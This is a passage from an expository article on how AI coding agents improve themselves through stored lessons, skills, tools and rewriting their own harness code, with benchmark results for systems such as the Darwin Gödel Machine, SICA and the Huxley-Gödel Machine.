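# Continual self-improvement of AI coding agents

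## What it means for a coding agent to improve itself

Continual self-improvement of coding agents is a line of artificial intelligence research on systems that write software and also change themselves based on their past work, keeping those changes for later work. A coding agent consists of a large language model (a neural network that produces text and code) and a harness, the program through which the model reads and edits files, runs commands and sees the results over many steps. Many agents carry nothing over from one job to the next. Research on retaining experience from past jobs is young and growing fast. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 108 methods, of which two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter of that year still incomplete.

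### One bug, from report to patch

Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, once checked usernames against the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`. A regular expression is a pattern that text has to match, and this one permits letters, digits, underscores and the signs `. @ + -` between the start mark `^` and the end mark `$`. In the Django bug report *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse pointed out that in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the very end of the text, so Django accepted "alice" followed by a line break as a valid name. Grosse suggested replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end.

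A coding agent given this job starts with the bug report and a copy of Django's code. Typically it searches for the validator, finds two versions in one file (one for plain ASCII names, one for names in any script), and writes a few lines of Python to confirm that the validator accepts the bad username. Then it replaces `$` with `\Z` in both patterns, reruns its script, and runs Django's existing tests to check that nothing else broke. The whole repair changes two lines, the same two as in the human fix reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

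How the agent goes about such a job depends on three things that a developer, or the agent itself, could alter before the next one. Zhou and colleagues write them as

A = (S, H, θ)

S stands for the stored assets: notes from earlier work, written procedures (usually called skills), small tools, and the standing instructions that go into the model's input. H is the harness in a narrow sense, the code that controls a run. It determines which actions the model can take, how error messages reach it, whether a second model reviews the patch, and when to stop. θ (theta) stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. "Harness" usually covers both S and H, since both are outside the model. Separating the three is useful because they differ in how much of the agent's behavior they affect. A note affects only the tasks in which the agent looks it up, while a change to the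 control code can affect every run. A change to the weights can affect every decision, and nobody can tell what changed by reading the weights.

Changing the harness can greatly affect an agent's accuracy even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, gives the clearest example. It kept an OpenAI model fixed and replaced Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with a generic one called Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the generic harness mostly slowed the model down rather than preventing it from solving the tasks.

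### Changing the program and changing the agent

The repair changed Django but not the agent, so an agent that discards the session will have to work out the quirk of `$` again next time.

Django's history shows how little even people carry forward from one patch to the next. In 2015 its maintainers had already fixed this same mistake elsewhere. Django's release note attributed the flaw to the use of `$` instead of `\Z`, most seriously in the check on email addresses, and Miggo's *CVE-2015-5144*, an entry in a database of security flaws, lists four validators that needed the fix. Yet the username patterns still ended in `$` when Grosse filed his report. Each fix was correct, but nothing preserved the lesson for use in the rest of the code.

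The agent changes only if something outlasts the session. It could write itself a note that `$` allows a trailing newline and that validators need `\Z` (a change to S). Its control code could start searching the rest of the repository for the same faulty pattern after every fix (a change to H). Or its developers could train the model on the record of the session (a change to θ).

None of these is sure to help. Suppose the note reads "always replace `$` with `\Z`". Following it would break working code that uses `$` to match the end of each line in a long text, so a correct patch can lead to a harmful note. A failed attempt may also contain a correct diagnosis that is worth keeping. The tests check the patch and provide very little evidence about whether the note is useful.

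Zhou and colleagues call a coding agent self-evolving, their word for self-improving, only if it meets four conditions. An identifiable part of the agent must change. The change must come from the agent's own coding experience, and later work must use it. That use must also improve the later work, compared with the agent before the change. The first condition excludes some well-known systems. Self-Refine has a model criticise and revise its own draft, and AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. They produce a better answer or a better program, but the agent itself does not change.

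That boundary is not always clear. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that algorithms like those AlphaEvolve finds feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. If a faster algorithm is used to train the next model, a task result has indirectly become part of an agent. The four conditions still classify this case correctly if we apply them to the whole system of people, software and models rather than to AlphaEvolve alone.

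### The loop

One round of self-improvement goes as follows. The agent runs a task, which yields a software result z (here the two-line patch), a trajectory τ (the record of its searches, edits and commands, with what came back), and feedback f (test results, error messages, perhaps a reviewer's comment). An update procedure U, the improver, takes the trajectory and the feedback and proposes a modified agent:

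A′ = U(A, τ, f)

The improver may be the same model under different instructions, a separate model, or a training algorithm. A′ replaces A only if the proposal passes a gate. The gate can be as loose as saving whatever the model wrote down, or as strict as rerunning both agents on a batch of tasks and keeping A′ only if it scores higher. The agent then goes on to other work, where the retained change may or may not make a difference.

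These steps can be far apart in time. An agent may propose a new tool after seeing five similar compiler errors, adopt it after a check, and use it again a month later in another repository. Some systems adopt changes in the middle of a task. Live-SWE-agent, for example, writes small utilities while it works on an issue and uses them on that same issue. Others wait until they have results from many tasks. Adopting a change early means relying on a small amount of recent evidence from one situation, while waiting allows broader checks but delays the benefit.

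Whether the round helped is a question about averages. For a task q, let s(A, q; B) be the agent's score when it may spend a budget B of computing. Zhou and colleagues define the gain as

ΔJ = average over tasks q of [ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

The most important choices in this formula are the tasks and the budget. The tasks must cover the range over which someone claims the benefit. If a note about regular expressions helps an agent on Django, that is not yet evidence that it helps on C++. The budget must be equal on both sides, because an agent that tries for longer will usually solve more. Seeing the agent retrieve its note and act on it is not enough to establish a gain, since it might have done the same thing without the note, or the note may have changed its behaviour without improving the results.

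A coding agent improves itself when its experience produces lasting changes that make its later work better. Self-improvement is recursive when the updated agent also carries out the next round of updates, as when an agent edits its own source code and the edited version makes the next edit. It is not recursive if a fixed outside program curates the agent's notes.

Whether the updated agent is a *better* improver than its predecessor is a separate question, and researchers use different terms for the distinction. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems whose gains strengthen their capacity to produce later gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursion, in which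 the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and no fixed outside check remains. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall into the bounded category. An agent that rewrote its own code for fifty rounds against one unchanging set of tests could therefore be recursive in the plain sense but bounded by Chen and colleagues' definition. To know whether it met Wu and colleagues' requirement, someone would have to measure whether it had become better at producing improvements.

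### Why software

Every step of the loop depends on feedback, and software provides unusually good feedback. When the username check fails a test, the output gives the exact assertion and the expected and actual values. The failure is also traceable, because version control stores the state of the code, the patch lists the changed lines, and the trajectory records what the agent tried. It is repeatable too, because an experimenter can use a container, a sealed copy of the operating environment, to run the old and new agents from the same starting point as often as needed. Zhou and colleagues argue that other fields offer one or two of these advantages and that software routinely combines all three.

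A coding agent's notes, tools and control code are text files in a repository, so an agent that can repair Django's validators can also edit these files. The model's weights are an exception, but the scripts that train them are code too. People find recursive self-improvement especially plausible for coding agents because the skills needed for coding tasks overlap with those needed to improve the agent, though how much they overlap is an empirical question.

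There is some evidence that good feedback matters as much as assumed here. Chen and colleagues rank the feedback signals in use from strongest (formal proof checkers) to weakest (a model's unaided opinion of its own work), and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is stronger.

But most of this feedback comes from execution outcomes such as test results. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 99 use these outcomes to build or select changes, and five use the judgments of human developers. Agents in these loops therefore learn very little about whether a maintainer would want to keep their code for ten years. The feedback is also not fully repeatable, even in a controlled setup. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) had fixed the software environment of every task in advance and still found nine tasks that were affected by changes on the internet.

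### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than coding agents. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He did not specify how a machine would find such improvements or recognise them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later example, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO, which modified its own rules of thumb but relied on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules.

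*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes using mathematical proof to judge whether a change to a machine is an improvement. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the starting program (including the searcher), what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It looks for code that would rewrite the machine and a proof that carrying out this rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the program alone. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

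Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search, and therefore any better rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better than waiting must account for those later rewrites, so the machine does not accept a small improvement that would rule out a large one. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

A Gödel machine cannot use an improvement that it cannot prove. It is named after Kurt Gödel, whose theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber adds that a realistic machine must also find its proofs within limited time and memory. A coding agent faces a more basic problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of weights will handle next year's bug reports after someone adds a line to its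 instructions.

Recent systems evaluate a changed agent by running it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes its name from the Gödel machine but requires no proof, has a model edit an agent's source code, tries the edited agent on coding tasks, and keeps an archive of variants for further editing. Testing needs no axioms and works on any change, but it lacks the guarantee of a proof, which covers everything the axioms describe. A test covers only the tasks in it, and a change can pass by luck or because it suits those tasks alone.

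### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public collections of tasks. *SWE-bench* (2023) gathered 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch should pass a set of hidden tests, including some that failed on the old code and others that already passed. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the problems.

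SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI chose in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole set. Models' training data had also included the answers. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, which is one of the 500, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-line patch, including the line numbers. Memorisation damages Verified more as a measure of absolute skill than as a comparison of one agent before and after an update, because a memorised answer raises both scores. Such comparisons can still mislead, because an update may simply help the model recall more answers.

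*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) applies the same method to longer tasks, with 731 in its public set. The tasks use Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by OpenAI, reports that the best models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

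According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, Polyglot consists of 225 hard exercises in six programming languages, taken from the teaching site Exercism, and the model gets a second attempt after seeing the test results from its first.

*Terminal-Bench*, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of the same name in which agents carry out whole jobs through a text command line, such as compiling old code, training a model or configuring a server. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Version 2.1, from May 2026, repaired 28 of these tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a top score of 87.4% on that version, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness in September 2026. With version 4.0, the maintainers began revising the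 benchmark continuously and removing tasks that all current models solve every time. They now raise the main version number whenever a revision makes new runs necessary, so a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

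## Keeping notes, skills and tools from past tasks

A coding agent can improve without changes to its weights or control code by storing something from one task and using it in another. In the notation A = (S, H, θ), only S changes. This is the most common approach, the main one in 51 of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed. The changes are easy to undo because anyone can edit or delete a note. Ren and colleagues observe that updates outside the weights are typically faster and easier to reverse than updates to the model.

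### From a past task to a stored lesson

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lesson could arise from work on xarray, a Python library for data processing. Its arrays carry metadata such as units, and they have a `where` method that keeps or replaces values according to a condition and preserves the metadata automatically. A separate function, `xarray.where`, gave users no control over metadata, and the agent had to add an option for this, called `keep_attrs`. The agent also made the existing methods depend on the new option, so they lost the metadata when the option was left unset, and a test failed. The agent corrected the default and reran the five relevant tests, which all passed.

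To learn from this, a memory system must first choose the trajectory. The final patch worked, but the mistake in the middle is the part most worth keeping. A language model then extracts a lesson, for instance that the existing `where` methods should preserve metadata when `keep_attrs` is unset. Zhou and colleagues describe the stored item as

m = (v, e, Ω)

where v is the knowledge, e the evidence for it (here the failing and then passing test), and Ω the conditions under which it applies. Many systems leave e and Ω implicit in the text of the note. When the agent later reaches some situation x, retrieval discards the items whose conditions x does not meet, ranks the others by relevance to x, and returns the top few. The system adds their text to the model's input, and the model decides what to do with it.

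### Lessons from earlier repairs

In *SWE-Exp*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such lessons from attempts to fix bugs. They ran an existing agent, SWE-Search, on SWE-bench Verified and collected its successes and failures. A language model then wrote "comprehension" lessons on understanding a problem and "modification" lessons on changing code. One modification lesson advises keeping the check on an input separate from the step that fills in a default value. For a new bug, SWE-Exp finds the ten past issues with the most similar error types, has a model pick the most useful one, and rewrites its lesson to fit.

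In one Django bug, an item from a fixed list of choices was converted to the wrong string. Without a lesson, the agent patched the code that prepares values for the database, which did not solve the problem. With a comprehension lesson, it defined the conversion on the choices themselves, which fixed the bug.

Using Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Exp solved 73.0% of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Search solved 70.8%, a difference of 11 tasks in 500. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3-0324, they solved 42.0% and 35.4%. The lessons do not explain the whole difference, because SWE-Exp also divides the work between a planning agent and an executing agent. Without lessons but otherwise unchanged, the DeepSeek version solved 37.8% (37.2% elsewhere in the paper), so the lessons added four to five points. When the agent was shown a past bug report and its correct patch instead of a distilled lesson, it solved only 36.0%.

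These lessons drew on information that an agent would not normally have. The system used the reference solutions to label attempts as successes or failures, and one of the published lessons cites the reference patch. The lessons also came from the same 500 tasks used for the final score, although Chen, Lin and colleagues excluded lessons from later issues in the same repository.

MemCoder learns mainly from people. Each commit in a project's version history records a change to the code and the developer's message about it. In *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model add keywords, a problem description, a root-cause analysis and a summary of the solution to each commit. As the agent works on an issue, it writes its own search queries and can retrieve only commits older than that issue. A second agent uses the results to write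 tests and a checklist.

On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the score from 68.4% to 77.8%. The baseline was the same system, built on the open-source harness OpenHands, without the new modules. Access to the raw commits raised the score to 73.0%, about half of the gain. The added descriptions brought it to 76.4%, and the second agent accounted for the rest. This is good evidence that developers' past work helps an agent. MemCoder can also store the agent's own solutions once a person has approved them, but the ablation study does not test this separately, so the gain is weak evidence that the agent learns from its own work.

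### General strategies

An agent in ordinary use has no reference patch to check its work against. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own model to judge whether each task succeeded. The model then writes up to three memory items per task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The advice covers what worked if the task appeared to succeed, or what to avoid if it appeared to fail. The memory starts empty and tasks arrive one at a time, so the agent can use only lessons from tasks it has already attempted.

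On SWE-bench Verified with a minimal harness, adding memory distilled from past trajectories raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. Both models also needed slightly fewer steps. Synapse, a method that reuses past trajectories without distilling them, scored 35.4% with Flash and 53.4% with Pro.

Ouyang and colleagues found that Flash judged its own attempts at web shopping tasks correctly 72.7% of the time. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results, so the method tolerates a fair amount of error on these tasks. Lessons from failed attempts also helped, as the success rate was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both. When the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0%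 of the time. A poor judge may do more harm in coding, since a wrong patch can look right until someone runs the hidden tests.

### Reusable procedures

A skill consists of step-by-step guidance and a description of when to use it. The CODESKILL system stores each skill as a text file with a title, a trigger and instructions. Task-level skills cover a whole type of job, such as finding and validating a fix. The agent can retrieve event-driven skills when something specific happens during the job, such as a particular error message appearing.

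A small separate model, Qwen3.5-4B, manages the collection. It reads trajectories and writes a skill if it finds something worth keeping. It can also revise an old skill when a new failure exposes a gap. It compares each candidate with similar skills in the collection, then adds it, merges it with an existing skill, or drops it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, trained this manager while keeping the coding model fixed. When the manager writes a skill, its reward is

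R = λR_Q + R_A R_E

R_Q is another model's rating of the skill's quality, and λ sets its weight. R_E is the agent's score on a related task with the skill, minus its average score on that task without it. R_A, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent followed the skill. If the agent normally solves a task one time in four and succeeds when given the skill, R_E is 0.75. If R_A is 0.2 because the agent mostly ignored the skill, the success adds only 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to the reward. Without R_A, the manager would receive the full reward for successes that had little to do with the skill.

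Across EnvBench (a benchmark about setting up software environments), SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, the agent's average pass rate was 11.03 percentage points higher with the skills than without them, and 5.10 points higher than with the best competing memory or skill method. Li and colleagues' reported relative gains imply average pass rates of roughly 29% without skills and 40% with them. They trained the manager on 350 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on the other 150, but a random split puts many of the same repositories in both sets. Terminal-Bench 2 was not used in training, so it is a better test of whether the manager's training helps with new kinds of work.

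### Tools written during the task

A tool is a program the agent can run, whereas a skill is text that the model has to interpret. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools during a task. According to Zhou and colleagues, it reflects on the results of its commands, adds tools for editing, searching or specialised analysis when it needs them, and revises them as it works. In the Django username repair, for example, such an agent might write a script that lists every validator whose pattern ends in `$`, and run it again after each edit.

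The agent can test a tool immediately, which is harder to do with advice. But a script that runs correctly may still waste time if an ordinary search would have found the same validators. Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses its tools within one issue, so its results are weak evidence about accumulating tools over many jobs.

### Retrieving the right lesson

Retrieving more lessons can make an agent perform worse. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, SWE-Exp solved 42.0% of tasks with one retrieved lesson, 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. ReasoningBank's score on web shopping also fell, from 49.7% with one past experience to 44.4% with four. MemCoder, limited to a single search, kept improving until it retrieved about eight commits, and declined only when the number became very large. This may be because MemCoder's commits come from the project under repair, so the eighth result is still likely to be relevant.

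How the agent uses a lesson also matters. In an early version of SWE-Exp, the planning agent could explicitly cite comprehension lessons in its instructions. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that it kept following these lessons even after it had explored enough of the code to form a better understanding. Placing the lesson in the model's input without requiring the model to use it worked best. ReasoningBank instead prompts the agent to discuss at each step whether each retrieved item is worth using.

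A relevant note can be wrong if the software has changed since it was written. Suppose an agent working on a weather program that uses xarray has stored the earlier lesson as "`where` keeps the units, so there is no need to set `keep_attrs`". A later version of xarray then reverses this default (a change invented for this example). The next task looks just like the old one, so a similarity search ranks the note first. The agent follows it, and the temperatures lose their label "kelvin". The program still runs, and tests that compare only the numbers still pass.

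Retrieval could have excluded the note if its stored condition Ω had named the xarray versions it applied to. Zhou and colleagues give a matching dependency version as one example of such a condition. But a condition that limited the note to the exact version in use when the agent wrote it would be too strict, because the agent would lose a correct lesson with every minor update. It may be better to store the few lines of code that established the lesson, so the agent can rerun them on the installed version before relying on the note. Chen, Liu and colleagues found agents making this general kind of mistake, adopting stored solutions whose assumptions did not fit the current task, as part of a wider problem of harmful lessons.

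### When to adopt a change

The systems above require very different amounts of evidence before they use or store something new. Live-SWE-agent uses a new tool almost immediately. ReasoningBank adds its lessons after every task, and the only check is the model's own judgment. CODESKILL first compares each candidate skill with the existing collection. MemCoder stores the agent's solutions only after a person has validated them.

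An early change may be based on a single case, but good evidence can take a long time to collect. Suppose a lesson raises the success rate from 50% to 60% on the tasks where it applies. An experimenter would need nearly 400 runs with the lesson and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Few lessons are worth that many runs. CODESKILL's training runs the agent only once with each new skill, which can teach the manager something over many skills but provides little evidence about any one of them.

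It makes sense, then, to adopt changes early if they are easy to make and undo, and to require more evidence for changes that affect every task. A tool kept for only one issue can do limited damage, while a standing instruction can mislead the agent for months. Waiting for more evidence also doesn't stop lessons from becoming outdated. The xarray note could have passed every check before the library changed, so lessons need to be rechecked when the software they describe changes.

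### What coding products store

Zhou and colleagues find that practical products favor stored assets that people can inspect and harnesses that they can edit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in persistent memory, and developers can add other memory systems to it. Chen, Liu and colleagues turned off the built-in memory to test five of these additions, which store quite different things:

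- Mem0 collects the user's prompts, the agent's replies, the names of modified files and short error reports from failed commands. It leaves out full file contents and general tool output, and condenses the rest into brief entries tied to a repository and user.
- Supermemory saves each new part of the session transcript, including selected tool calls and results. It then extracts individual facts and links them to the passages that support them.
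- Claude-Mem records observations from the agent's use of tools, along with summaries of sessions.
- A-Mem has the agent write its own notes, which a model then tags and links to related ones.
- MemOS turns the conversation into short statements, and keeps the source messages with them.

Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, built up its memory by solving earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order, then attempted a later task from SWE-bench Verified. Chen, Liu and colleagues blocked access to published solutions because, even without memory, the agent solved 93% of the tasks with unrestricted web access, compared with 73% under the restrictions. They focused on 133 tasks the agent had failed in at least two of three preliminary runs. In fresh runs without memory, it solved 35.3% of these. When the history contained only related tasks, it solved an average of 39.9%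 across the five memory systems. The best single result was 42.6%, from Claude-Mem with a longer and more mixed history. Memory also made the agent fail some tasks it could otherwise solve.

The researchers also tried giving the agent its complete past trajectories. With these, it solved up to 39.6% of the hard tasks and, across all the tasks tested, took about a third fewer steps than without memory, though the model had to read far more text. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that condensed notes omit useful details, such as the order in which the agent inspected the code and what it had already tried, so the agent must work them out again.

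## Rewriting the agent's own program

Besides storing notes and skills, a coding agent can rewrite its own harness. It writes a patch to the harness's source files and runs the patched version. The patch changes the control code (H) and often the tools and standing instructions (S). The weights (θ) stay fixed, so the old and new agents run on the same model.

Most of the experiments described here start from the same simple agent, which has one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. The editor can only display or overwrite whole files. Using it to replace `$` with `\Z` in Django's username patterns would mean writing out the whole file again, and any copying mistake could introduce a bug. An obvious improvement is an editor that changes only the relevant lines, and two of the systems below, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, built one for themselves.

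### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine ("Darwin" from here on) keeps an archive of agents, any of which can produce the next one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started the archive with a single agent and its benchmark score. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The search program draws a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few working children.
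2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's source code and the record of a task it failed, including the hidden tests and their results. It then describes one general improvement in the style of a bug report.
3. The parent takes this report as a coding task and edits a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks. In the SWE-bench experiment it starts with 10, and attempts 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
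5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the rest.

In the first step, an agent's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

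Keeping weaker agents paid off in the SWE-bench run. Two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their own parents, and a program that kept only improvements would have thrown them away. The agents could edit only themselves, since the archive, the choice of parents and the tests belonged to a fixed outside program. (A later system, Hyperagents, makes the improvement procedure editable too.)

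After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a 200-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source harness that SWE-bench's maintainers had checked, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On all 225 Polyglot exercises, with o3-mini as the model, Darwin's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It rose more on the 50 exercises that guided the search, from 14.0% to 38.0%, so some of that gain probably came from choosing agents that happened to do well on those 50.

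A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with about $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the method with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
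| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. Another version is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement because the starting agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves. Its final score was 11 points below the full method's on SWE-bench and 10 points below on Polyglot. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3% for the full method. We would expect these results if improved agents were also better at editing agents.

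The comparison has weaknesses, though. On SWE-bench, the fixed-editor version cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full method. Each version also ran only once, so luck could explain the difference in their scores. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Which agent to build on

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always builds on the best agent so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, defined "best" by a mixture of accuracy, cost and speed:

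U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and a task that reaches the 300-second limit earns half of U. An agent that solves a task in 100 seconds for $2 gets about 0.87. If it fails after the same time and spending, it still gets 0.37, so the formula gives considerable credit for speed and low cost.

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. The score reached 38% at iteration 4, fell to 27% by iteration 8, jumped to 47%, fell back to 27% at iteration 13, and reached 53% at iteration 14. A bad version did little lasting damage because the next edit could start again from the best one. But 53% was the highest of 16 scores on a small set of tasks, so it may somewhat overstate the agent's ability. It is also not directly comparable with Darwin's 50.0%, since the two used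 different tasks and SICA began with a more elaborate agent.

SICA and Darwin both treat a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent is worth building on. This can be misleading. An agent might score well because of a complicated workflow that later edits keep breaking, while a weaker agent with a clean set of tools might be much easier to improve.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its whole lineage. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine ("Huxley") estimates a clade's promise as

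promise = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

Here is an invented example:

| | Own results | Descendants' results | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Huxley would usually build on B, because B's descendants have done well, even though A itself is more accurate. The choice varies because Huxley uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a lineage with few results, so new lineages are sometimes picked. As the budget runs out, the draws become less random.

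Huxley also separates creating agents from testing them. It assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that are doing well, so an agent that fails its first few tasks uses little of the budget. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of task attempts so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate by comparing it with the best score that any of an agent's descendants eventually reached, excluding results that would give away the answer. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for Huxley's estimate, 0.44 for the score that guides SICA, and 0.29 for the one that guides Darwin. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more data. Without weighting, they are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so Huxley's advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot,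 Huxley's estimate was clearly better with or without weighting.

The resulting agents differed less than one might expect from these correlations. With a budget of 800 task attempts per method and a starting agent at 40%, Huxley reached 56.7% (34 of 60 tasks), Darwin 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). SICA's run broke down before using half its budget. The saving in computing was clearer, as Huxley used 517 CPU-hours and Darwin 1,231. In a larger run with GPT-5 mini and all 500 Verified tasks, Huxley improved the agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent's score on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, also rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

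### Comparing failures before making an edit

In Darwin and Huxley, each edit responds to one failed task, which could have failed for many reasons. If the task requires the agent to search the code, edit a file and install a package, any of these steps could have caused the failure. If the agent also fails a task that requires it to edit a file and write tests, and both failures have the same cause, the problem must be editing.

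*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) adds this kind of comparison to Huxley's search. Some edits still respond to a single failure. For others, the agent looks for a common weakness in two of its own attempts at different tasks. It can also compare its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded, the comparison may show what it did differently. The failing agent then writes its own version of that behavior instead of copying the other agent's code. These comparisons need no extra tests because they use attempts already in the archive. However, the search favors tasks that some agent has failed, so that different lineages have more tasks in common.

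Liu and colleagues ran Mendel and Huxley with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, allowing each 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Mendel raised the agent's score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and Huxley raised it to 73.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Mendel raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and Huxley raised it to 77.9%. The agents produced in the Polyglot runs then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the starting agent scored 16.7%. Mendel's agent scored 26.7%, while Huxley's scored 13.3%, lower than the starting agent.

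These results suggest that comparing lineages helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages and kept those between tasks, Mendel scored 74.6% on Polyglot, less than Huxley's score, even though Huxley makes neither kind of comparison. Either comparing tasks is harmful by itself, or results vary by several points from run to run, and there were too few independent runs to tell which.

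### Judging an edit by reading the code

Running every new agent on benchmark tasks is slow, so some recent systems have a model read the new code instead. SIFT, by Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, shows a judge model the full source code of two agents and asks which is better. It compares each new agent with up to ten strong ones and gives every agent i a strength θᵢ, chosen to fit the model

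P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

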